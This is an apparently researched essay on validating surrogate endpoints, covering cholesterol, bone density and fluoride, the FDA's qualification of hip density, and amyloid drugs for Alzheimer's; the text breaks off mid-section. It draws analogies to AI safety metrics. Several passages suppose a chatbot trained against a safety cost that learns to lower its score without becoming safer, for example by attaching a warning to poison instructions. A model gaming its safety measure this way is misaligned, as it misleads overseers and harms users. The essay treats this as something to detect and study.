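Prentice's first condition is also hard to verify, because it requires showing that a difference is zero. A small trial will fail to find a clear difference for almost any surrogate. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, point out that this kind of test can only rule out poor surrogates.

Freedman and colleagues suggested estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for:

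proportion explained = 1 − (effect adjusted for the surrogate ÷ unadjusted effect)

The adjusted effect comes from comparing treated and untreated people with the same surrogate value. If the surrogate accounts for the whole treatment effect, the two groups have no remaining difference in outcome and the proportion is 1.

They tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, an early cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. The men took the drug or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. The table shows how many had a heart attack or died of heart disease after the first year, grouped by their cholesterol at the end of that year. (The numbers of men include an adjustment for length of follow-up.)

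| Cholesterol at one year (mg/dl) | Placebo | Cholestyramine |
|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | 0 of 7 (0.0%) | 9 of 106 (8.5%) |
| 180–230 | 8 of 91 (8.8%) | 34 of 675 (5.0%) |
| 230–280 | 78 of 1,069 (7.3%) | 54 of 742 (7.3%) |
| 280–330 | 64 of 636 (10.1%) | 23 of 304 (7.6%) |
| Above 330 | 18 of 115 (15.7%) | 10 of 61 (16.4%) |
| All men | 168 of 1,918 (8.8%) | 130 of 1,888 (6.9%) |

If lower cholesterol explained the whole benefit, the two percentages in each row would be equal apart from chance. This holds for the largest group. In the other groups, sometimes the first percentage is higher and sometimes the second, but some of those rows contain very few events.

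Freedman and colleagues measured the drug's effect as a change in the logarithm of the odds. The effect was −0.261 before adjustment for cholesterol and −0.131 after, so the proportion explained was about 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 5.91. The proportion explained isn't a true proportion, and it exceeds 1 whenever the adjustment reverses the direction of the effect.

The interval was so wide because the drug's overall effect was only about 2.1 times its standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate). Freedman and colleagues calculated how large the effect would have to be, relative to its standard error, to give a clearer result, assuming that the surrogate explained all of it. Researchers would have about a 92 percent chance of showing that the surrogate explained at least half of the effect if the effect were four standard errors. They would have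 only a 73 percent chance of showing that it explained at least three quarters, even with an effect of eight standard errors.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of a trial's size, so the cholestyramine trial would have needed roughly 13,000 men for its estimated effect to reach four standard errors, and 53,000 to reach eight. A trial that large would settle whether cholestyramine prevents heart attacks, so the surrogate would be useful only for judging other drugs. Freedman and colleagues thought that a surrogate validated for one treatment could be used for others that work through the same pathway, but that bridging step failed with torcetrapib.

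### The surrogate paradox in a hundred patients

Prentice's condition and the proportion explained both compare treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate value. But researchers measure the surrogate after treatment has begun, and treatment may have changed who has which value. Randomization makes the two groups similar overall, but it doesn't ensure that treated patients with a bad surrogate value are similar to untreated patients with the same value.

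The following hundred patients show how badly this can go wrong. Each row says what would happen to those patients with and without treatment.

| Patients | Surrogate if untreated | Surrogate if treated | Outcome if untreated | Outcome if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Bad | Good | Survive | Survive |
| 30 | Good | Bad | Survive | Die |
| 10 | Bad | Bad | Die | Die |

The first 60 patients survive whether their surrogate is good or bad. The next 30 survive only if it is good, and the last 10 die either way. Treatment affects survival only through the surrogate.

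Treatment doubles the number of patients with a good surrogate, from 30 to 60 out of 100. Patients with a good surrogate also survive more often in both groups. Without treatment, all 30 survive, compared with 60 of the other 70. With treatment, all 60 survive, compared with none of the other 40. A good surrogate makes nobody worse off, and 30 patients would live with one but die without it. Yet treatment lowers survival from 90 percent to 60 percent.

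This is the surrogate paradox, and torcetrapib may be a real example. In the table, the paradox arises without any side effects, because the drug improves the surrogate in people who didn't need the improvement and worsens it in people who depended on it.

Prentice's first condition fails here. Among patients with a bad surrogate, 60 of 70 survive without treatment (86 percent) and none of 40 survive with it, so the surrogate value alone does not determine the risk. Researchers with survival data for both groups would see this immediately, but they would be comparing mostly different kinds of people. Most untreated patients with a bad surrogate come from the first row, while most treated ones come from the second.

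### Principal stratification

To compare like with like, the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed in 2002 that researchers group patients by the pair of surrogate values they would have with and without treatment, rather than by the value they turned out to have. Weir and Taylor describe these groups, called principal strata, and the three rows of the table are examples. Treatment can't move anyone from one stratum to another, because each stratum is defined by both values.

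Frangakis and Rubin then required what they called causal necessity, meaning that treatment can affect the true endpoint only if it affects the surrogate. Write S(0) and S(1) for a person's surrogate without and with treatment, and T(0) and T(1) for the corresponding outcomes. For every surrogate value s, the requirement is:

among people with S(0) = S(1) = s, the distribution of T(1) is the same as that of T(0)

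A surrogate is a principal surrogate if the treatment has no effect on the true endpoint among patients whose surrogate it doesn't change. A surrogate fails this test if, for example, the drug kills patients whose surrogate it didn't change. Frangakis and Rubin also wanted the surrogate to predict the true endpoint well in later studies that measure only the surrogate.

The surrogate in the table of a hundred patients satisfies causal necessity, because treatment leaves it unchanged only in the last ten patients, who die with or without treatment. It is therefore a principal surrogate, yet treatment still lowers survival by 30 points. It is also a "strong" surrogate, meaning that the entire effect of treatment passes through it. *Criteria for surrogate end points*, which gave the surrogate paradox its name, shows that the paradox can arise with principal surrogates, strong surrogates and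 the "statistical" surrogates that meet Prentice's condition.

Medical researchers also can't observe the strata. A patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so one of the two surrogate values is always missing, and researchers must fill it in using assumptions. AI developers have less of this problem because they can put the same question to the old and new models, score both answers, and ask people to judge how harmful each one is. They would need several answers from each model, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. They still couldn't observe what a real user would have done with the other model's answer.

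### Comparing effects across many trials

*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) replaced the proportion explained with two numbers, according to MacCormick and colleagues. The adjusted association measures how closely the surrogate and the true endpoint go together among patients on the same treatment. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint divided by its effect on the surrogate. If a drug lowers a surrogate by 10 points and prevents 2 deaths per thousand patients, the relative effect is 0.2, and one might expect a drug that lowers the surrogate by 20 points to prevent 4 deaths per thousand.

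A single trial can't show whether the next drug will have the same ratio. Statisticians therefore moved to meta-analysis, which combines many trials. For patient j in trial i, with Z equal to 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, the standard model is:

S_ij = α_S + a_Si + (β_S + b_Si) × Z_ij + error

T_ij = α_T + a_Ti + (β_T + b_Ti) × Z_ij + error

The number β_S is the average effect of treatment on the surrogate across all the trials, and b_Si is how far trial i departs from that average. β_T and b_Ti are the same for the true endpoint. The α and a terms describe the untreated patients. The model then yields a measure of trial-level surrogacy, given by Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*:

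R²_trial = 1 − Var(b_T | a_S, b_S) ÷ Var(b_T)

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation between trials in a treatment's effect on the true endpoint that its effect on the surrogate predicts. A value of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. The correlation of 0.57 that Ritchie and colleagues found for checkpoint inhibitors corresponds to an R² of about 0.32. Researchers can also calculate R² in two stages, by estimating both effects in every trial and then fitting a line through the results, which takes much less computing.

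*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares two surrogates from breast cancer. One is pathological complete response, which means that the tissue removed at surgery, after drug treatment, contains no remaining tumor. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of later relapse or death (hazard ratio 0.44). But drugs that produced more complete responses did not predictably prevent more relapses and deaths (trial-level R² 0.03, confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

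Critics objected that 12 trials were too few, that the treatments differed too much and that the patients had different types of breast cancer. Some argued for accepting complete response as a surrogate because of the strong association in individual patients. Buyse and colleagues reject this because no association among patients, however strong, can show what happens when a drug changes the surrogate.

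The other surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. In eight trials of drugs for one type of early breast cancer, its trial-level R² for predicting overall survival was 0.85 (confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00), excluding one outlying trial. Part of this agreement is automatic, because a death counts in both measures. Using disease-free survival could roughly halve the time to a result, since it took about 6 years for 20 percent of patients in the trials to relapse or die, and about 13 for 20 percent to die.

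A surrogate can predict patients' outcomes but not a drug's effect on those outcomes if the drug has effects that bypass the surrogate, or if some underlying factor improves both the surrogate and survival. Buyse and colleagues add a third reason, which they consider the most important: doctors react to the surrogate. Doctors may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response, which can cancel out the advantage of the drug that produced more complete responses.

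Similar reactions could distort a safety cost. If a company has a human review every chatbot answer with a high safety cost before the user sees it, those answers may do little harm. If a new model's answers score lower, fewer of them would be reviewed, and harm could rise because more of the model's mistakes would reach users.

A high R² can also fall over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, an analysis of 10 trials found a trial-level R² of 0.98 between the effects of drugs on progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) and their effects on overall survival. At the time, patients whose cancer grew had few further options. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that progression-free survival became less predictive of how long patients would live as more treatments became available after the cancer had grown.

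The method's reliability depends on how many trials are available, and bone density is one of the few surrogates for which researchers have collected dozens. Researchers can test an AI evaluation the same way by treating each past change to the model as a trial.

### How large must the improvement be?

A developer cannot tell from an R² whether a particular improvement is large enough to trust. The German health technology institute IQWiG has proposed cut-off values for such statistics, but Weir and Taylor doubt that one number can suit every context. They describe an alternative called the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can infer a benefit on the true endpoint.

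Suppose a developer has plotted the results of many past changes to a chatbot and fitted this line:

drop in harm = 0.6 × drop in safety cost − 1

Harm is in harmful answers per 10,000, and the results scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1. If a new change lowers the cost by 2 points, the line predicts a drop in harm of 0.2. That is small compared with the scatter, and there is about a 42 percent chance that harm has actually risen. To be reasonably safe, the developer wants the whole 95 percent prediction interval to lie above zero:

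0.6 × drop in safety cost − 1 − 1.96 > 0

This requires a drop of at least 4.9 points, which is the surrogate threshold effect. A proper calculation would also include the uncertainty in the developer's estimates of the line and the scatter, which would raise the threshold somewhat.

R² can be misleading here because it depends on how much the past changes varied in their effects on the safety cost. With the same scatter around it, this line would have an R² of 0.90 if those effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, but only 0.26 if the standard deviation were 1 point. Similarly, Shafie Khorassani and colleagues point out that the surrogate paradox remains a real risk when treatments typically bring only small benefits, even if the two effects are strongly correlated. When the benefits are large on both measures, the risk can be slight despite a weak correlation.

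In *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) hide the true result of one drug trial, predict it from the surrogate and the other trials, and check whether the true result falls inside the predicted interval. They repeat this for every trial. AI developers could check their own predictions the same way, by hiding the measured harm from each past model change in turn.

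By the threshold test, a larger drop in the safety cost is better evidence that harm fell, but optimization pressure can also produce a large drop by exploiting errors in the measurement. If all the past changes were rewritten instructions, the line would be a poor guide to whether a model trained directly against the cost was safer, even if the model's cost fell by 15 points, far above the threshold.

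### VanderWeele's three routes to the paradox

According to Shafie Khorassani and colleagues, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele judged the many-trial approach the most effective way to assess the risk of the surrogate paradox. MacCormick and colleagues caution that even this approach doesn't rule the paradox out. VanderWeele also identified three ways the paradox can arise. When there are few past trials, people can use what they know about the treatment to check for each of the three.

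A treatment may harm patients without acting through the surrogate, and this harm may outweigh any benefit that comes through the surrogate. Encainide and flecainide probably harmed patients this way. With a safety cost, one has to check whether the change to the model could cause harm that the cost does not measure. In the warehouse, someone would have had to check whether any part of the robot besides its bumper could hit people.

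Confounding can also create the paradox, when another factor makes the surrogate and the true endpoint correlate. For example, chatbot answers about poisons get higher harm scores than answers about recipes, and they hurt people more often. Score and harm will therefore be closely correlated across all conversations, even if rewording an answer about poisons lowers its score without making it safer. So the developer should check whether low-scoring answers do less harm than high-scoring answers to the same question.

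Finally, the treatment may improve the surrogate in some people while the surrogate matters for others, as it did in the hundred patients. A developer therefore needs to know whether the safety cost fell in the conversations where a safer answer would have prevented harm. Training might lower the cost scores of thousands of harmless answers by removing swear words, but raise the scores of a few answers to people in serious danger. The average would still look excellent, so the developer would have to compare the old and new models separately on the conversations where a bad answer could do the most damage.

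VanderWeele's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for avoiding the paradox. If the answer to all three medical questions is "probably not," doctors can be more confident in a surrogate. A "yes" does not prove that the surrogate will mislead them, because a drug can have a harmful side effect and still save more people than it kills.

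## Bone density, which misled for one drug and was validated for others

Osteoporosis researchers have an unusually large number of trials across which to compare effects. In osteoporosis, bones lose mineral and break easily. Doctors diagnose it by measuring bone mineral density, usually with a DXA scan, which uses low-dose X-rays at two energies. Density looks like an excellent surrogate for fractures, and the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH) sets out the case in *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update 1* (2016). In laboratory tests, density accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the differences in bone strength. In a study of 9,704 American women, those in the lowest quarter for hip density broke a hip about ten times as often as those in the highest quarter.

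### Fluoride

Sodium fluoride adds bone to the spine, and Kleerekoper, who tested it in 84 women, wrote that, as a result, "a reduction in vertebral fracture rate would be expected." Uncontrolled studies had also suggested that the drug reduced these fractures.

In 1990 Lawrence Riggs and colleagues published a four-year trial of 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who had already broken a vertebra. They randomly assigned the women to 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo, and gave all of them calcium. Compared with placebo, fluoride raised bone density by 35 percent in the lower spine and by 12 and 10 percent at two sites in the hip, but density fell by 4 percent in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone.

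The women on fluoride had 163 new vertebral fractures and the women on placebo had 136, a difference that chance could explain. The fluoride group had three times as many fractures elsewhere in the body, 72 against 24. The European Food Safety Authority used the trial to set its 2005 limit on fluoride intake, according to its *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* (2025). Women in several fluoride trials also had leg pain, which the authority's experts interpreted as a sign of incomplete fractures.

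Kanis, Mallette and colleagues argued in *Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis* that the trial's design might have magnified the risks and minimized the benefits. But Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000) combined the results of several trials in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* and also found that fluoride increased bone density in the spine without reducing vertebral fractures. Higher doses led to more fractures outside the spine.

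There are two explanations, and both may be right. Fluoride added mineral to the spongy bone inside the vertebrae but thinned the compact bone that makes up most of the radius shaft, so a scan of the spine missed the loss. The new bone was also of poor quality. According to IFP, an American think tank, fluoride replaces part of the mineral in bone to form fluorapatite, which makes the tissue denser but more brittle.

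Regulators had accepted bone density as a surrogate, but they became wary after fluoride. Since the mid-1990s, companies have had to show that a new osteoporosis drug prevents fractures. According to IFP, such a trial typically enrolls 10,000 to 16,000 people and costs more than $500 million.

### The SABRE regression

In 2013 a group of academics started SABRE, the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint, to restore confidence in bone density as a surrogate endpoint. *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025), from the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR), reports that the group collected 52 randomized trials with 160,000 patients from about 15 companies.

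The central analysis rests on far fewer trials. Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, had 22 placebo-controlled trials with the necessary data, and only 14 or 15 of them entered each regression on density at 24 months. Each trial supplies one point, however many patients it had. The regression fits this line:

log(relative risk of fracture) = a + b × (density change on drug − density change on placebo)

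The relative risk is the risk of fracture on the drug divided by the risk on placebo, so its logarithm is zero when the drug makes no difference and negative when the drug prevents fractures. Density change is the average percentage change at the total hip, a standard region of the scan. Trials with more precise fracture results get more weight.

| Type of fracture | Trials | Patients with fractures | R² (95% confidence interval) | Surrogate threshold effect |
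|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebral, seen on X-ray | 14 | 4,402 | 0.73 (0.33–0.84) | 1.43% |
| Hip | 14 | 837 | 0.41 (0.02–0.65) | 3.07% |
| Nonvertebral | 15 | 6,440 | 0.53 (0.11–0.72) | 2.13% |
| All clinical | 15 | 7,353 | 0.71 (0.32–0.83) | 2.04% |
| All | 15 | 10,459 | 0.66 (0.25–0.80) | 1.83% |

If a new drug raises hip density by at least 3.07 percentage points more than placebo does, the 95 percent prediction interval for its effect on hip fractures includes only reductions. The threshold does not show how large the reduction would be.

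Researchers often treat a surrogate as strong if its R² is at least 0.65, and bone density reaches that in three of the five rows. R² is lowest for hip fractures, the most serious kind. This is at least partly because they are rare, so each trial estimates the treatment's effect on them imprecisely, and that noise lowers R² even if the underlying relationship is strong. But the confidence interval starts at 0.02, so the relationship could also be weak.

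The highest R² is also somewhat suspect, because it is for an outcome that is partly a surrogate itself. According to *Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention*, only a third of the vertebral fractures that doctors find on X-rays cause symptoms. The row for all clinical fractures, which excludes those without symptoms, is more reassuring.

Individual patient records let the SABRE researchers estimate the proportion explained much more precisely than in the cholestyramine trial. FNIH gives 65 percent for hip fractures, with an interval from 31 to 98 percent. The researchers could also count fractures by a common definition. Their earlier analysis of 38 published trials had found no significant link between hip density and nonvertebral fractures, and some of those trials had counted fractures at only six sites in the body. Better definitions probably account for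 part of the improvement, though the two analyses also used different trials. An AI developer comparing harm across several years of model releases would have the same problem if reviewers had changed what they counted as harmful.

### Would the rule have judged past drugs correctly?

A smaller trial gives a less certain estimate of the density gain, so a drug could clear the threshold by luck. Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this risk in *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*. They drew simulated trials of 100 to 1,000 patients from the records of large completed ones, 1,000 times for each, and checked how often the density rule agreed with the fracture result of the original trial.

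Agreement leveled off at about 500 patients. Above that size, the rule matched the vertebral fracture result in at least 90 percent of simulations for 9 of 11 trials. It did the same for all three trials with hip fracture results and all five with results for all clinical fractures, though these are small numbers of trials. A stricter rule, which required the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the threshold, reached 90 percent agreement on vertebral fractures in only 7 of the 11 trials.

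These results support using trials of 500 people instead of 10,000, at least for drugs like those already tested. They are weaker evidence about new drugs, because the simulated patients came from the same kind of past trials used to set the thresholds.

Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, applied the thresholds to three trials that were not used to set them. In each, patients took a bone-building drug and then one that slows bone loss. All three treatments exceeded the thresholds for vertebral and clinical fractures, and all three reduced both. This is encouraging, but because every treatment worked, the trials can't show whether the thresholds would identify one that doesn't reduce fractures.

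The closest the threshold has come to detecting a failure is in a trial of PTH 1-84, a parathyroid hormone drug. Patients taking it had slightly more clinical fractures than patients on placebo, and their density gain at 12 months fell short of the threshold. The threshold can also be too strict. FNIH notes that teriparatide, a related drug, barely changes hip density in the first 18 months but still reduces nonvertebral fractures.

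### What the FDA qualified

On 19 December 2025 the FDA accepted total hip bone density as a validated surrogate endpoint, the top grade in its glossary. The measure is the percentage change from baseline at 24 months, by DXA (FDA, 2025). Companies may use it in place of fractures in phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally come before approval, when testing experimental treatments for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The acceptance doesn't cover men. The FDA had earlier told the SABRE team that extending it to people who lose bone because of corticosteroids might be difficult, because they lose bone differently.

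The announcement gives no threshold and does not restrict the type of drug. *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* (Kawaguchi, 2026) points out that the decision concerns differences between groups of patients. It does not mean that a doctor can tell from one woman's scan whether her treatment will prevent a fracture.

Bone density also does not measure a drug's safety. Odanacatib fell on or close to the regression line, so density predicted its effect on fractures well. But Merck, its maker, abandoned the drug after a trial of more than 16,000 women showed an increased risk of stroke. A trial of 500 women would very likely have missed this risk. FNIH acknowledged the danger and suggested larger and longer studies, perhaps after a drug is on the market.

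The project took twelve years, even though doctors had been measuring density since the 1980s and the trials were already complete. The researchers spent much of that time finding the data, because companies had merged or sold drugs to one another. Each data transfer also needed its own legal agreement. The researchers had other jobs and raised only about $2 million, some of it from the National Dairy Council. IFP blames the incentives, since a qualified surrogate helps every company in the field but only a few pay for the work.

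The FDA accepted the full analysis plan in 2022 and promised a decision by January 2025, but took almost a year longer. *PDUFA VIII could boost US FDA biomarker qualification program resources, incentives*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, notes that bone density was the first surrogate endpoint to qualify through the FDA's biomarker qualification program. Before the FDA qualified density, it had already let one company, Entera Bio, plan its main trial around it.

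An AI company repeating the exercise would find it easier to start, because it already has the records of its own past models. But it would have only those records, and 14 trials was already a small sample.

### Would the rule have caught fluoride?

None of the 22 trials in the regressions tested fluoride, and fluoride isn't on FNIH's list of the drugs in the wider database. The earlier analysis of published trials required DXA scans at the start and end of each trial, so it could not have included Riggs's trial, which began before DXA came into clinical use in 1987.

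On density alone, fluoride would probably have passed the rule, even though it raised the risk of breaking a bone. Riggs and colleagues did not report total hip density, but they measured two sites within that region, the femoral neck and the trochanter. If density there rose steadily over the four years, the gains at 24 months were about 6 and 5 percent, well above the 3.07 percent the rule requires for hip fractures.

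Measuring the hip instead of the spine offers some protection. *Efficacy and Safety of Postmenopausal Osteoporosis Treatments*, which combines many trials, ranks fluoride first among treatments for raising spine density but near the bottom for total hip density. Some fluoride regimens might therefore have failed the rule, though for the wrong reason.

The SABRE team had proposed two further safeguards. A company would have to show that its drug produced bone of normal or better quality in laboratory or animal tests, and that it reduced vertebral fractures in a randomized trial. Fluoride would have failed the second requirement, since neither Riggs nor Haguenauer and colleagues found a reduction in vertebral fractures. The FDA replied that it was reasonable to consider accepting density without direct evidence on vertebral fractures, and its announcement mentions neither safeguard.

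IFP argues that fluoride was an exception and that today it would never reach patients, because the FDA expects companies to show in animals that denser bone is also stronger. If so, the animal test would keep such a drug from patients, not the density rule. Researchers worked out why fluoride was an exception only after the trial had gone wrong.

### A surrogate and the drugs it was tested on

Whether bone density is a valid surrogate depends on the drug. It is a fairly good one for the drugs in the SABRE regressions and a bad one for fluoride. Prentice made the same point about surrogates in general, but the bone data help with the harder problem of deciding whether a new intervention belongs with those for which bone density was validated.

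The obvious way to sort the drugs is by mechanism, and most of the SABRE drugs slow the cells that break down bone. When Vilaca and colleagues refitted the line using only these drugs, R² barely changed, going from 0.73 to 0.78 for vertebral fractures and from 0.71 to 0.65 for clinical ones. Their conclusion that density works regardless of mechanism is stronger than the data can support, because leaving out the other mechanisms removed only two trials at 24 months. A wider comparison at 12 months, with five such trials, gave similar results.

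Still, drugs that slow bone loss and drugs that build new bone fall near the same line. IFP's account of fluoride suggests why. The other drugs act on the cells that maintain bone and leave its chemistry alone, so a given density still corresponds to roughly the same strength, whereas fluoride changed that relationship. Kawaguchi warns that a drug with a new mechanism may need additional evidence if it prevents fractures in ways that hip density doesn't reflect. The same caution surely applies to a drug that causes fractures in such ways.

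Training a chatbot to lower its safety cost could similarly make an answer with a given cost more dangerous than it used to be. Suppose a cost model gives lower scores to answers that contain a warning. The chatbot could learn to add a warning to instructions for making a poison and leave the instructions intact. A developer can't tell whether this has happened from the name of the training method, because reinforcement learning might preserve the relationship between score and danger in one case and ruin it in another, depending on what the chatbot learned to exploit.

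Bone researchers can load a bone until it breaks and compare its strength with its density. A developer can run a similar test by taking answers with the same score from the old and new models and asking people to judge how harmful they are without knowing which model wrote them. If the new model's answers are more harmful, the relationship between score and harm in past models no longer applies. Finding no increase in harm is less conclusive, because the sample may miss the rare answers that do the most damage.

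The amount of training matters as well as the kind. Fractures outside the spine rose with the dose of fluoride. Similarly, a cost model that remains accurate during a short training run may not remain accurate during one ten times as long.

Osteoporosis researchers also have the advantage that their old trials tested drugs similar to those doctors prescribe now, because no drug with a new mechanism has reached the world market since romosozumab, which the FDA approved in 2019. AI developers change their training methods much faster. The first few models trained in a new way have no comparable past results, so developers must measure harm from those models directly, as the cardiologists in CAST did by counting deaths.

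## Amyloid and drug approval on unproven surrogates

The evidence for hip bone density took decades to accumulate, and patients with fatal diseases can't always wait that long. Since 1992 the FDA has had a faster route called accelerated approval. A company may sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, which is the middle grade of surrogate in the agency's glossary. In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug helps patients. The FDA converts the approval to a traditional one if the trial shows that it does, and can withdraw the drug otherwise.

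The most disputed use of this route came in 2021, when the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it removed a protein called amyloid from the brain. The agency already had contradictory results on patients' symptoms.

### The case for early access

Accelerated approval began as a response to the AIDS epidemic, when people were dying while new drugs were still in trials. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, credit it with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one kind of leukemia. Merck says its cancer drug pembrolizumab reached patients about three years sooner this way. One study they cite estimates that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months per patient.

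Everyone involved in accelerated approval knows that some of the drugs will turn out not to work. The FDA limits this route to severe, irreversible conditions with few other treatments, where a patient may reasonably prefer an unproven drug to none. Of the 278 accelerated approvals granted from 1992 to 2021, half became traditional approvals, in a median of 3.2 years. The route also lets small companies earn money before paying for a large trial, and some drugs for rare diseases might not exist without it.

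Dawoud, Naci and colleagues (2021) argue in *Raising the bar for using surrogate endpoints in drug regulation* that regulators should use surrogates much more sparingly. They cite an estimate that surrogates shorten the development of cancer drugs by about 11 months compared with measuring survival. They point out that patients who have run out of options can sometimes get an experimental drug through "expanded access" programs, without the FDA approving it for everyone.

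### Two trials of aducanumab

Amyloid forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. According to the amyloid hypothesis, these plaques set off the damage that kills nerve cells. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (Chen, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026) cites genetic evidence for this, including families whose inherited mutations cause both a build-up of amyloid and the disease. Doctors can measure plaque in living patients with a PET scan, which detects a radioactive tracer that sticks to the plaque. But plaque builds up over decades and levels off years before symptoms appear, so removing it from someone who already has symptoms might come too late.

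In 2015, Biogen, aducanumab's maker, began two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,650 patients each. Patients with early Alzheimer's disease received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo every four weeks. The main outcome was the CDR-SB, a score from 0 to 18. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* explains that a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows them, then rates six areas of life, such as memory and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe).

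In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis of their pooled data predicted that the drug would fail. Six months later the company announced that the prediction had been wrong for EMERGE, where patients on the high dose had worsened by 1.35 points over 78 weeks, against 1.74 on placebo. *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* gives a confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.69 for this 0.39-point difference. The drug also reduced amyloid in both trials, but in ENGAGE, the same review reports, patients on the high dose did 0.03 points worse than patients on placebo.

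Biogen's researchers looked for reasons why the trials' results differed. They found that changes to the protocol had let more patients reach the full dose, especially in EMERGE, because it enrolled more slowly. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* puts the share who reached it at 29 percent in EMERGE and 22 percent in ENGAGE. Chen and colleagues add that a few patients in ENGAGE's high-dose group declined extremely fast. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers found them after seeing the results. The difference could also be due to chance. A simple average of the two trials gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, with a confidence interval from slight harm to a benefit of 0.39.

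### The approval and the objections

The FDA's advisory committee voted against traditional approval. The agency instead granted accelerated approval in June 2021, on the grounds that less plaque was reasonably likely to mean slower decline. Three committee members resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

Critics objected most to the switch to accelerated approval. A surrogate is supposed to stand in for outcomes that nobody has had time to measure, but Biogen had measured them for 18 months in two large trials. *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the FDA's own statisticians found no association between changes in amyloid and changes in patients' symptoms in those trials. In 2022 a congressional investigation raised the possibility that the FDA had used accelerated approval to get around evidence too weak for traditional approval.

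The wider evidence was also poor at the time. Dawoud and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Ackley and others, published earlier in 2021, which concluded that lowering amyloid has at most a small effect on cognition. According to Chen and colleagues, a later team corrected inconsistencies in the meta-analysis's data, added newer trials and found a significant effect, but the FDA did not have that analysis in June 2021.

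Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, responded by covering aducanumab and similar drugs approved on a surrogate only for patients in randomized trials that measured meaningful outcomes. The regulator had allowed that evidence to come after approval.

Biogen began a confirmatory trial of aducanumab, called ENVISION, but ended it in 2024 when it gave up the drug, so the trial never showed whether aducanumab works. 康 (2026) writes in the Taiwanese news report *抗阿茲海默症藥物療效定義引論戰 醫療界籲以病患為中心* that Biogen discontinued the drug after controversy over its trials and scrutiny from regulators.

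### Lecanemab and donanemab

Lecanemab, the next amyloid drug, had a much clearer result. In the Clarity AD trial, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on the CDR-SB over 18 months, against 1.66 on placebo, a difference of 0.45 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67). The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 and, based on Clarity AD, traditional approval that July. Donanemab also slowed decline in a large trial and received traditional approval in July 2024.

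Lecanemab and donanemab both remove a lot of amyloid plaque. Researchers measure amyloid in Centiloids, a scale on which 0 is the average for people without plaque and 100 is the average for people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's dementia. *Clinical amyloid and tau positron emission tomography imaging in Alzheimer's disease* gives an average reduction of about 55 Centiloids for lecanemab at 18 months, and more than 80 for donanemab in an earlier trial.

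The effect on patients is much smaller. Lecanemab's average benefit on the CDR-SB is slightly less than half a point, which is the smallest possible change in one of the scale's six ratings. European regulators initially refused both drugs, partly because of this limited effect, and approved them only after re-examination.

The drugs also cause amyloid-related imaging abnormalities, which are swelling or small bleeds visible on a brain scan. *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* (2026), from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, reports brain swelling in 119 of every 1,000 people on such drugs, compared with 12 on placebo. It found no increase in deaths. Most of the trials did not report how many of the people with swelling had symptoms, so it is hard to say how serious the problem is.

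An amyloid scan doesn't measure swelling or bleeding. *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs* (Ren, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites research that links the rate of these abnormalities to the amount of amyloid removed. A company that chose among antibodies only by how much plaque they cleared might therefore also select for side effects.

### What amyloid predicts now

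Ren and colleagues repeated the bone researchers' density analysis for amyloid. They collected 23 randomized trials of seven antibodies, with 39 comparisons between a dose and a placebo, and fitted a line relating each drug's effect on amyloid to its effect on the CDR-SB. They measured amyloid by the strength of the tracer's signal relative to its signal in a reference region of the brain.

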